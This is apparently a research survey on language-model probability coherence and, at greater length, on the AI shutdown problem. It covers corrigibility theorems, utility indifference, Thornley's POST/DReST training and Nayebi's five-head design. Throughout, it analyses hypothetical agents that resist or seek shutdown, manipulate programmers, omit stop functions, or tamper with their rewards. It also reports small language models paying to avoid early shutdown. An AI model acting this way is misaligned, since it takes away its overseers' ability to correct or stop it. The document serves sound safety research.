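A coherent model scores 0, but none of the 16 models averaged 0. Fourteen had positive scores, from 4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative scores, −5.1 and −7.7. If a pair of answers has a skew of 16.6, a bettor can sell both tickets and make a sure profit of 0.083 per unit staked.

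Cho and Koshiyama call positive scores optimistic and negative ones pessimistic, but the formula doesn't support these labels. The score is P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two probabilities leaves it unchanged. A model scores 15 whether it gives 60% for success and 55% for failure or the reverse. A positive score means that the model tends to overestimate whichever outcome the question mentions, or that it overestimates one outcome by more than it underestimates the other. The paper's own example of a distorted forecast, 70% for success and 15% for failure, scores −15, which would count as pessimistic. The scores are good evidence of incoherence, but they don't show whether a model is too optimistic.

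When the scenario stated the relevant probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, the skew disappeared. The models could therefore apply the rule that the two answers should add up to 100, but they did not apply it when they had to estimate the probability themselves and saw only one of the questions.

Training after the initial text-prediction stage also changed the skew, and sometimes made it worse. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with their chatbot versions. The skew fell in all five Qwen models and rose in all four Llama models. Qwen3-14B went from 16.1 to almost exactly 0, while Qwen3-4B went from almost exactly 0 to −15.5. The comparison is less reliable for some of the Llama models, because their base versions often failed to answer in the required format.

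Two other tests covered five of the 16 models. The models gave "A and B" a higher probability than A alone in only 0% to 10% of cases. But in 27% to 47% of cases, their probabilities moved the wrong way as the evidence in a scenario grew stronger. De Finetti's theorem doesn't rule out these last errors, because deciding which way a piece of evidence should count takes a judgement about the world that the laws of probability don't supply.

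### Is incoherence unavoidable?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models will always be open to Dutch books, however much they improve, because they choose words by how likely they are to come next. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 40% probability when asked "Is A true?", 40% when asked "Is B true?", and 80% when asked "Is A or B true?". These probabilities are coherent if A and B can't both be true. But if the model always outputs the most likely word, it will deny A, deny B and affirm "A or B". Goldstein extends the argument from yes-or-no answers to stated probabilities and to choices.

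The extension assumes that the model gives varying probabilities when asked the same question repeatedly. For example, a model might answer "30%" six times out of ten and "80%" otherwise when asked about A, and "70%" six times out of ten and "20%" otherwise when asked about its negation. If the two questions are asked in separate conversations, the answers will fail to add up to 100% in 48% of cases. If the model always gave the same pair of coherent answers, there would be nothing to exploit. Averaging many answers to each question would also remove the incoherence in this example, since both averages are 50%.

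Goldstein acknowledges that a model may avoid the problem within a single conversation, where its earlier answers are part of the input. The argument is therefore most relevant to systems that send a model related questions separately and act on each answer. It gives a reason to expect some inconsistency in such systems, but not necessarily enough to matter.

### From finite checks to logical induction

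As Andrews notes, all these tests share with logical induction the principle that probabilities are acceptable if nobody can make a guaranteed profit from them. Beyond that, the tests provide no evidence that language models behave like logical inductors. The logical induction criterion concerns an endless series of prices and every efficient trader, while the tests compare a handful of answers at one time. Changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether the criterion is met, so a model could fail every test and still be part of a process that meets it, or pass every test and be part of one that doesn't.

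The subject matter also differs, because logical inductors learn from a growing list of proofs and the forecasting questions are about elections, prices and other events that no proof will settle. The program that removed arbitrage from forecasts resembles the price-setting stage of the logical induction algorithm, but it used a fixed set of logical relations and didn't learn from how earlier questions turned out. Its failure to improve accuracy therefore doesn't test logical induction either.

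Some experiments come closer to testing specific properties of logical inductors. The criterion implies that an inductor's current probability approaches the probability it expects to have later, on average. Andrews cites a 2026 study in which Kim and colleagues found that language models' predictions violate a related requirement and that fine-tuning reduced the violations. A more direct test would be to give a model a long series of calculations that it can't finish in time, then check whether its probabilities come to match the frequency of each answer before the results arrive. Even that would test only one consequence of the criterion over a limited period, and it wouldn't guarantee what the model does next.

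## Theorems on why an agent might resist or seek shutdown

Flaws in an AI system's probabilities or preferences do less harm if people can switch the system off in time. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. But a highly capable AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Researchers have since proved several theorems about when an agent has a reason to interfere with its own shutdown, and they disagree mostly about the theorems' assumptions.

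### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider an agent that maximises expected utility and has a shutdown button. They look for a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
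4. It builds new agents and subsystems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises *N*, the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to specify their goals.

Soares and colleagues model an agent that takes one action, observes whether the programmers press the shutdown button, and then takes a second action. A separate utility function, *S*, rewards shutting down properly. They acknowledge that *S* would be hard to write, since an agent operating heavy machinery could endanger people by stopping at once.

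The simplest design uses *N* if the button stays unpressed and gives a fixed reward *c* for shutting down after a press. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can manipulate them to change that chance to 10% or 90%, but its work is then worth only 9. Leaving them alone gives an expected utility of 5 + 0.5*c*. Preventing a press gives 8.1 + 0.1*c*, which is better if *c* is below 7.75. Causing one gives 0.9 + 0.9*c*, which is better if *c* is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that manipulation is always better than leaving the programmers alone if *c* is low enough or high enough, even when manipulation makes the work less valuable. As that loss of value shrinks, the range of *c* for which the agent leaves the programmers alone narrows towards 10, the value of the normal work.

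### Utility indifference and its failures

A fixed reward doesn't stay in the safe range. If the agent wins a lottery, for example, its future work becomes more valuable and it gains a reason to prevent shutdown. Armstrong's method, utility indifference, adds a correction term that keeps the two cases equal. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility is *N* if the button stays unpressed and *S* + *f*(*a*) after a press, where *a* is its first action and

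f(a) = E[N | unpressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

The first part of *f* adds the utility the agent would have expected from continuing its work, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is therefore E[*N* | unpressed, *a*] whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press. After a press, nothing it does can change *f*, so it does what *S* rewards and shuts down.

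But this design fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines. Including a stop function takes effort, which lowers *N* from 10 to 9. Leaving it out lowers *S* from 0 to −1,000, because the machines would keep running after a shutdown. Without the stop function, *f* is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the agent expects −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 if someone presses the button. With the stop function it expects only 9, so it leaves the function out. Because *f* subtracts *S*, any damage to the shutdown cancels out of the agent's expected utility. *utility indifference*, a LessWrong page about an earlier version of the method, applies the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

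The design also distorts how the agent treats risk, because the agent chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. Suppose *N* is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[*N* | unpressed] is 10 and the agent builds the arm, which violates the third requirement. By the same logic, it would remove an arm that presses the button after heads, which violates the second. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

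According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with the stop function, but the agent still acts on false beliefs and takes bad gambles. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that if a cruder version only compensates the agent for what it could expect once people can shut it down, the agent will keep them from being able to do so for even a small benefit. It might find another use for the button's hardware.

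Soares and colleagues proved that these particular designs fail. They also showed that the fourth and fifth requirements conflict if the fifth means that the agent must act exactly like a maximiser of *N* until someone presses the button, because such a maximiser would never spend resources on a stop function. They did not prove that every utility function fails under a looser reading of the fifth requirement, and wrote only that it "seems possible" that no simple combination of *N* and *S* works. They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the problem with the coin, but considered the problem with the stop function harder.

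### Thornley's theorems

The results so far assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Thornley proves a more general theorem about an agent that has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to bring one about. The options affect only the probability of a press, which shuts the agent down at once. The theorem has six conditions:

- Option set independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
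- Backward induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: the agent is indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button.
- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't mind if some probability moves from one to the other.
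- Transitivity.
- Better chances: the agent prefers *X* to *Y* if and only if it prefers a higher chance of *X*, with *Y* otherwise, to a lower one.

If an agent meets these conditions and prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause one. Suppose one agent values running at 10 and shutdown at 0, and another has these values reversed:

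| Action | Chance of a press | Expected value if running is worth 10 | Expected value if shutdown is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Press | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

The first agent resists shutdown and the second seeks it. Neither leaves the button alone.

The theorem doesn't depend on these numbers. The agent reasons by backward induction, so it treats each action as a lottery between the pressed and unpressed outcomes. The two indifference conditions ensure that the agent doesn't care about the attempt to influence the button in itself, so the three lotteries differ only in their probabilities. The Better Chances condition then implies that the agent chooses the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

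Soares and colleagues warn that a shutdown-seeking agent might deliberately cause harm to persuade people to press its off-button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that this danger is not so serious and that such agents are a promising approach, partly because an agent with access to its own off-button will press it.

An agent with no preference between the two outcomes escapes the theorem. Thornley's second theorem shows that such agents are rare if their preferences are also complete. For example, suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long life, and prefers more facts for a given length of life. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, then by transitivity it prefers a long life with 3 to that short life. It can therefore be indifferent between each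 short life and at most one long life, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. A useful agent needs to distinguish good results from bad ones, so it will have many preferences about when it shuts down.

The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to interfere with the shutdown button. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and a second step without discoveries is worth nothing to it. It will then give up the 50 facts if doing so prevents a shutdown before the second step and lets it discover the 101. An agent too impatient to make such trades would be safer but much less useful.

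These theorems don't apply to utility indifference, because it violates option set independence. Its correction term makes the value of shutting down depend on what else the agent could have done. An agent that avoids the theorems' conclusions can still fail in the ways Soares and colleagues found.

### Rewards that an agent can rewrite

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a stronger-sounding result about Soares and colleagues' requirements. Nayebi restates them as five conditions: shut down when asked, don't prevent a press, don't seek one, create only successors that respect shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue the normal goal. The agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards in an environment with three special features:

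- The action OFF shuts the agent down, after which it receives a reward of 0 forever.
- The action REWIRE replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

Proposition 1 states that no single reward function can satisfy all five conditions across all environments of this kind. Suppose the largest genuine reward is 1 per step, REWIRE raises it to 3, and each step counts 90% as much as the one before. Pursuing the intended goal is then worth at most 10 in total, OFF is worth 0, and REWIRE is worth about 30. The agent won't choose OFF because continuing is worth more, and it will tamper with its rewards instead of pursuing the intended goal. Nayebi concludes that this violates the second and fifth conditions. The proof also adds a high-reward state that the agent can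 reach only through a catastrophe, to show that reward can lead the agent into one.

The proof is short because the environment already includes actions that tempt the agent. The proof sets the value of OFF to 0, but a designer could reward the agent for shutting down after a button press. Tampering would still yield more than any such reward, so the result depends mainly on REWIRE. REWIRE tempts an agent only if it cares about the rewards it will receive after tampering. An agent that judged the future by its present reward function might see no benefit in them. The proposition therefore gives a good reason not to rely on a single reward signal that the agent can change, but it doesn't show that every agent with one reward function resists shutdown. Nayebi's alternative uses several utility functions in strict order of priority.

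### Which goal does training produce?

Thornley's theorem doesn't establish which outcome a trained agent will prefer. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to estimate this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" explained its training rewards equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

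Krakovna and Kramar consider all the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour in training. The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or move on to other states that it never saw in training. Suppose one of these functions gives a one-time reward of 5 for shutdown and a reward of 1 for each visit to a certain room. If the agent can return to the room often enough that its visits add up to 3 after discounting, the room is worth 3 in total and the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes the room worth 15 and shutdown worth 1, so the agent stays on. The swapped function fits the training data just as well, because the agent never visited either state in training.

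If there are *n* such rooms, every reward function that favours shutdown has *n* swapped versions that don't. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for nine rooms. To conclude that the agent will probably avoid shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible functions. They list this as a simplifying assumption, along with non-negative rewards, little discounting and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any familiar state.

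Thorstad objects that the equal-probability assumption makes everything an agent has learned irrelevant outside its training data. An AI model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one. But under the assumption, a reward function that favours leaving the albino snake alone is no more likely than an otherwise identical one that favours stealing it. The objection is convincing against the numerical conclusion, since networks do apply what they have learned to new cases. They can also apply the wrong lesson, as the CoinRun agent did. The theorem shows that training data alone can leave the goal undetermined, so predicting which goal an agent will learn requires evidence about how training generalises.

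The swapping argument builds on earlier theorems by Turner and colleagues, which show that most reward functions favour keeping options open. Thorstad makes a related objection to those theorems in a companion paper, arguing that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it has.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with an incentive to keep its off switch working. The robot aims to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what the human wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models this uncertainty by having Nature move first and choose the action's value, which only the human knows.

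Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human would allow the action only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is better because the human's decision gives the robot information about its own goal. If the robot thought the switch worked at random, a press would carry no such information and deferring would have no advantage.

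This doesn't contradict Thornley's theorem, which assumes that the agent's choice affects only the probability of a press. In the off-switch game, the choice also affects the action's expected value when the button isn't pressed. The action is worth only 2 on average if the robot disables the switch, but 10 if the robot defers and the human leaves the switch alone.

The robot's reason to defer weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, which exceeds the 2 from acting without deferring only if *e* is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it defers only if *e* is below 5%. Its reason to defer can therefore disappear as it learns what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give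 the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident would disregard a competent adult for the same reason.

Nayebi cites a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues showing that giving the human more information, or the robot less, can reduce the robot's incentive to wait. One reason is that the robot reveals something to the human by waiting.

Carey shows that a programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey a shutdown instruction. In one example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human says about which case applies, and it also ignores an instruction to shut down. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of all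 cases, which is an expected loss of 2.5. The human can gain at most 2 in the other cases, so using the robots has a negative expected value whatever the human does.

Programming the robot to always obey the shutdown instruction fixes the problem in this example. The human can then ask for the safe action and switch off any robot that starts on the risky one, which gives an expected gain of 0.9. But the problem returns if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the instruction works. Carey's example is serious because people want an off switch most when the rest of the design has failed.

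Soares and colleagues had made a similar objection to uncertain utility functions. A system told to maximise people's internal satisfaction might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, and study people to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The system's uncertainty has to include the possibility that its whole description of the goal is wrong.

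### What changes when someone asks the agent to shut down

Thorstad's earlier objection, that nobody in Thornley's model asks the agent to shut down, has two versions. In the first, a request gives the agent information, as in the off-switch game. Suppose running is worth 10 if all goes well and −100 if it leads to a catastrophe, while shutdown is worth 0. For an agent that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, the expected value of running is 8.9. If an urgent request from people who know the situation raises its estimate to 20%, the expected value of running falls to −12 and the agent prefers to shut down.

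This version keeps all six of Thornley's conditions but changes which outcome the agent prefers. The theorem then implies that the agent will try to get the shutdown button pressed. Thornley would count that as a failure, because solving the shutdown problem requires an agent that doesn't try to cause a press. Thorstad drops this requirement, seeing nothing undesirable in an agent that encourages shutdown when its own actions would lead to a catastrophe. The argument does require the agent to care about the catastrophe and trust the people making the request. Carey's faulty robot does not qualify, because its reward function counts the disaster as a benefit.

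In the second version, the agent cares about honouring the request. It is then no longer indifferent between defying a request and complying with it, even if everything else is the same, so it violates indifference to attempted button manipulation. In the earlier example, Prevent was worth 9 and Leave 5. If defying a request lowers the value of Prevent to the agent by 6, Prevent is worth only 3, and the agent leaves the button alone.

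Thornley had considered training agents to dislike manipulating the button, but doubted that anyone could be sure of the result. The aversion might be too weak. If running became worth 100, Prevent would be worth 90 − 6 = 84 and Leave only 50, so the agent would still choose Prevent. The aversion might also be too narrow. An agent trained not to block the button could still mislead people about its behaviour, build a decoy button or enlist other agents to block the real one. Because there is no simple formula for what counts as manipulation, training against each method in turn might produce a list of specific aversions instead of a general aversion to manipulation.

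Thorstad replies that engineers need to train this particular aversion only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that *always* do what people want, but an agent can fall well short of that and still stop when someone urgently asks it to. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the theorem as a prediction of disaster. But an engineer who wants assurance before deploying a powerful agent still needs evidence that the agent's respect for requests is strong and general enough.

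## Designs that give up one axiom

Respect for shutdown requests is hard to train and test because it depends on what people want. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, while avoiding it by doing good work doesn't. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore looks for a simpler property to train, using the shutdown theorems as a list of conditions that an agent could violate, and proposes giving up one of them, completeness.

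### Preferences only between lives of equal length

A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley wants agents to satisfy a condition called POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories":

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

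An agent here counts as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and as having no preference if it chooses between them at random. In the earlier example of short and long lives with 0 to 5 discoveries, a POST agent has no preference in any of the 36 pairs of one short and one long life, but it still prefers four discoveries to three when the lives are the same length.

This seems to imply that the agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent is never certain when it will be shut down. Whether it resists or complies, there is some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. The agent is therefore choosing between lotteries with the same possible shutdown times, and POST allows preferences between those.

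The agent needs to be neutral, meaning that it never gives up anything it values to move probability from one length to another. More exactly, if option X is at least as good as option Y for every possible length, and better for at least one, the agent chooses X. Thornley derives neutrality from POST and some further conditions. The main one is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give up anything to make one of them more likely, just as someone with no preference between ice cream flavours won't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks the flavour.

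Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip:

| Action | Chance of a long life | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 90% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

A maximiser of expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because doing so gives the agent one more paperclip however long it ends up running. The proposal is attractive because the agent allows shutdown even though its goal is useless to people.

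Neutrality alone doesn't settle choices where one option is better in a short life and the other in a long one. Thornley therefore adds conditions under which the agent gives each length a fixed weight and sums the weighted values, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose the agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. With equal weights, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. That is sensible if the probability of early shutdown is 1%, but the agent would also invest at 99%, when investing earns only 3 cents on average.

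The argument also requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent worse off for at least one length and better off for none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, since resisting uses up time and energy, but he discusses two exceptions. An agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button by accident, so people should have several ways to switch it off. Or it might treat surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power. It might then expect 0 paperclips in a short life and 10 in a long one if it resists, compared with 1 and 3 if it allows shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving after a *minimal* effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost nothing into resisting and would almost certainly fail. This is reassuring only if low-effort attempts rarely work, which is less clear for a very capable agent.

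### Could the agent lose its incomplete preferences?

Ordinary training tends to produce complete preferences in this behavioural sense. If an agent can always tell what state it is in, some deterministic policy earns the highest reward, so training may remove random choice. Thornley's solution is to hide some information from the agent during training, so that only a random policy is optimal.

An agent might also complete its own preferences to protect itself from money pumps. As in the debate about completeness, Thornley answers that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but an engineer only needs it to be possible. A POST agent therefore has no need to change itself, but further training with ordinary rewards might still remove POST, so developers would have to check for it after each stage.

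### Rewarding random choice between lengths

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, turn the proposal into a training method called DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories). They test it in gridworlds, which are small grids of squares where an agent moves around collecting coins. Each run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. The training works as follows:

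1. The agent plays a series of runs in the same gridworld, without being able to remember earlier runs or tell which run it is in.
2. In each run, a coin of value *c* earns a preliminary reward of *c*/*m*, where *m* is the most that the agent could have collected in a life of the length it chose.
3. The program multiplies this by a factor that shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

In run *i*, the reward for a coin is

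λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here *N* is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With two runs, two lengths and λ = 0.9, the factor in the second run is 0.95 if the agent repeats its first length and 1.05 if it switches. The agent can't deliberately alternate, because it doesn't know which run it is in. If it chooses the long life with probability *p*, the two lengths differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = ½. The best policy is therefore to choose each length with probability ½ and then collect as much as possible in the time available.

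Thornley and colleagues measure these two behaviours separately. With *L* for the length and *C* for the value of the coins collected, the scores for a policy π are

Neutrality(π) = −Σ P(L = l) · log₂ P(L = l)

Usefulness(π) = Σ P(L = l) · E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l)

When the agent can choose between two lengths of life, its neutrality is 1 if it chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Its usefulness is the average share it collects of the coins available in a life of the chosen length. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the DReST reward over more than one run has the highest possible score on both measures.

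Their first agents learned each gridworld separately, using a table of situations and actions. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on many gridworlds, then tested them on new ones.

| Test | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
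| One gridworld, table | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| New gridworlds, PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| New gridworlds, A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the other agents. They did worse than the others on the gridworlds they had trained on, but were more useful by this measure on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting randomly kept the DReST agents from memorising the training gridworlds.

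The method also assumes that designers know *m*, the best possible result for each length, but they won't know it for complex tasks. Thornley and colleagues therefore tested the method without dividing by *m* in a gridworld with two coins. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other, so a rough estimate of *m* may be enough.

### Language models that can pay for more time

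A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies DReST to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each training prompt describes a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offers better and worse results, either at the default shutdown time or after the model requests extra time. On new kinds of task, both trained models split their choices almost evenly between the best option without extra time and the best option with it.

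A second test is closer to the real concern because the models can give up points to change the *probability* of early shutdown. In one prompt, a speech will score 4 if shutdown comes early (60% likely) and 9 if it comes late. The model can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the effort lowers both scores by one point. Doing so raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would refuse. The models had not trained on choices of this kind.

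| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Prompts where paying is the likelier choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This supports the step from POST to neutrality, since a model that had only learned to answer at random would have moved towards 0.5. But a neutral agent would never pay, and these models still pay with probability 0.23 to 0.30. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved the result for *every* length, so it may partly have learned a cruder rule against influencing the shutdown time. The comparison is with the models before any fine-tuning, so it doesn't separate the effect of DReST from that of fine-tuning on such prompts in general.

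The first version compared DReST with an ordinary reward on a smaller Llama model that could gain time by influencing a human overseer. The model influenced the overseer 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after DReST. The 47% figure is weaker evidence for neutrality, because choosing at random would give about the same result.

### The safety tax

A safety tax is performance that developers give up for safety. Thorstad objects that POST imposes a high one, because there are often good reasons to want a longer life. In a gridworld like Thorstad's, an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that extends its life to five steps and then collect two coins. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two coins. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer life offers 100 coins, the ordinary agent gets 100 and the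 neutral one averages 50.5. Both agents have a usefulness score of 1 in both cases, because the score compares each run only with other runs of the same length.

The loss can grow without limit as the longer life becomes more valuable, and it can be more than half of the total. If there are ten possible lengths and only the longest offers much value, a neutral agent gives up about 90% of the total.

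Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from ordinary usefulness. They don't use the expected number of coins because an agent could do well on that measure only by preferring longer lives, and such an agent might resist shutdown. They plan to test how well neutral agents pursue goals when the length of their lives isn't held fixed.

Part of the objection applies only to gridworlds, where the agent controls its lifespan completely. An agent that is uncertain about its lifespan wouldn't choose it by coin toss, but it would still refuse to spend money to run longer. If its server lease were about to expire, it wouldn't spend $10 on a renewal to save an unfinished job worth $1,000, because paying would leave it $10 worse off at any given lifespan. A person could renew the lease instead, so the loss of usefulness should be small where people supervise the agent closely and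 larger where they want it to work alone for weeks.

Thorstad also compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that they will be better off with the money whether or not they are jailed, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers a similar charge by pointing out that this reasoning is a mistake only for someone who would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A POST agent has no corresponding preference between a long life and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. Its users may well have that preference, though, and the agent's reasoning can harm them.

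### Five rewards in order of priority

Nayebi's design gives up the single reward signal that the impossibility result in the previous section ruled out. It replaces it with five separate measures, called heads, from the highest priority to the lowest:

1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for any change in the probability that the off switch works.
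3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for side effects, measured by how much an action changes other things of value, such as an intact power supply.
5. The task itself, with a value between −*B* and *B*.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, with weights far enough apart that lower heads can't outweigh higher ones. One requirement is that

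α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

For example, let *B* be 1 and the weights be 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1. The agent loses 2 × 10 = 20 if it acts without approval. It could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 from the third, fourth and fifth heads, so it waits.

A weighted sum is still a single number, so the design's guarantees come from what the heads measure and how large their weights are. They also assume that the agent can't replace the sum with something larger, which the agent in Nayebi's impossibility proof had an incentive to do. Of the conditions in Thornley's theorem, this design violates indifference to attempted button manipulation, because the agent now cares about switch interference in itself.

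### How much error the guarantees allow

For a single decision, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, avoids side effects and then does the task as well as it can. A second theorem allows for imperfect learning:

P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (ε_plan + 4ε_model)

Failure means that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes a side effect that the fourth head penalises. The three Δs are the margins by which the penalties exceed the possible gains. ε_plan is how far the agent falls short of the best expected total, and ε_model is the error in the learned sum. If each margin is 3 and each error is 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 5%.

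However, ε_model is the *largest* error over all possible situations. Developers usually measure average error on test data, and a reward model with a good average can be badly wrong in rare cases. Nayebi accepts that the remaining problem is to learn accurate heads from data with wide enough coverage. Thornley's worry about narrow aversions also applies here, since a head trained on data without decoy buttons may not penalise them.

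The theorem for many steps is much weaker and offers no practical assurance about an agent that plans ahead. It requires every margin to exceed 2*B*ₘₐₓ · γ/(1 − γ), where *B*ₘₐₓ is the sum of the first four weights plus *B*α₅, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. The third margin is always smaller than α₄, and *B*ₘₐₓ is more than four times α₄, so the requirement can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The first gridworld agents used a γ of 0.95. The bound also multiplies the errors by a factor that grows with the number of steps, and for any γ below 1/9 this factor exceeds 400 million after ten steps.

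In open-ended settings, attackers might overwrite an agent's values, so people would want to verify the altered agent. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. For any program, one can build an agent that does nothing while the program runs and breaks the rules if the program halts. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

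People can still verify particular agents. Nayebi also argues that checking is efficient over a fixed number of steps. Repeated trials would reveal common violations within that period, but they can't distinguish a violation that never happens from one that is extremely rare.

### Comparing the two designs

| | POST with DReST | Five heads |
|---|---|---|
| What it gives up | Completeness | A single reward signal, and indifference to button manipulation |
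| Main cost in performance | Won't pay for more time, even when users would benefit | Waits for approval of every action and avoids side effects |
| What training must get right | Random choice between lengths, which are easy to observe | Accurate measures of deference, switch access, truth and side effects |
| Evidence | Gridworlds and multiple-choice tests of small language models | Proofs, strongest for a single decision |

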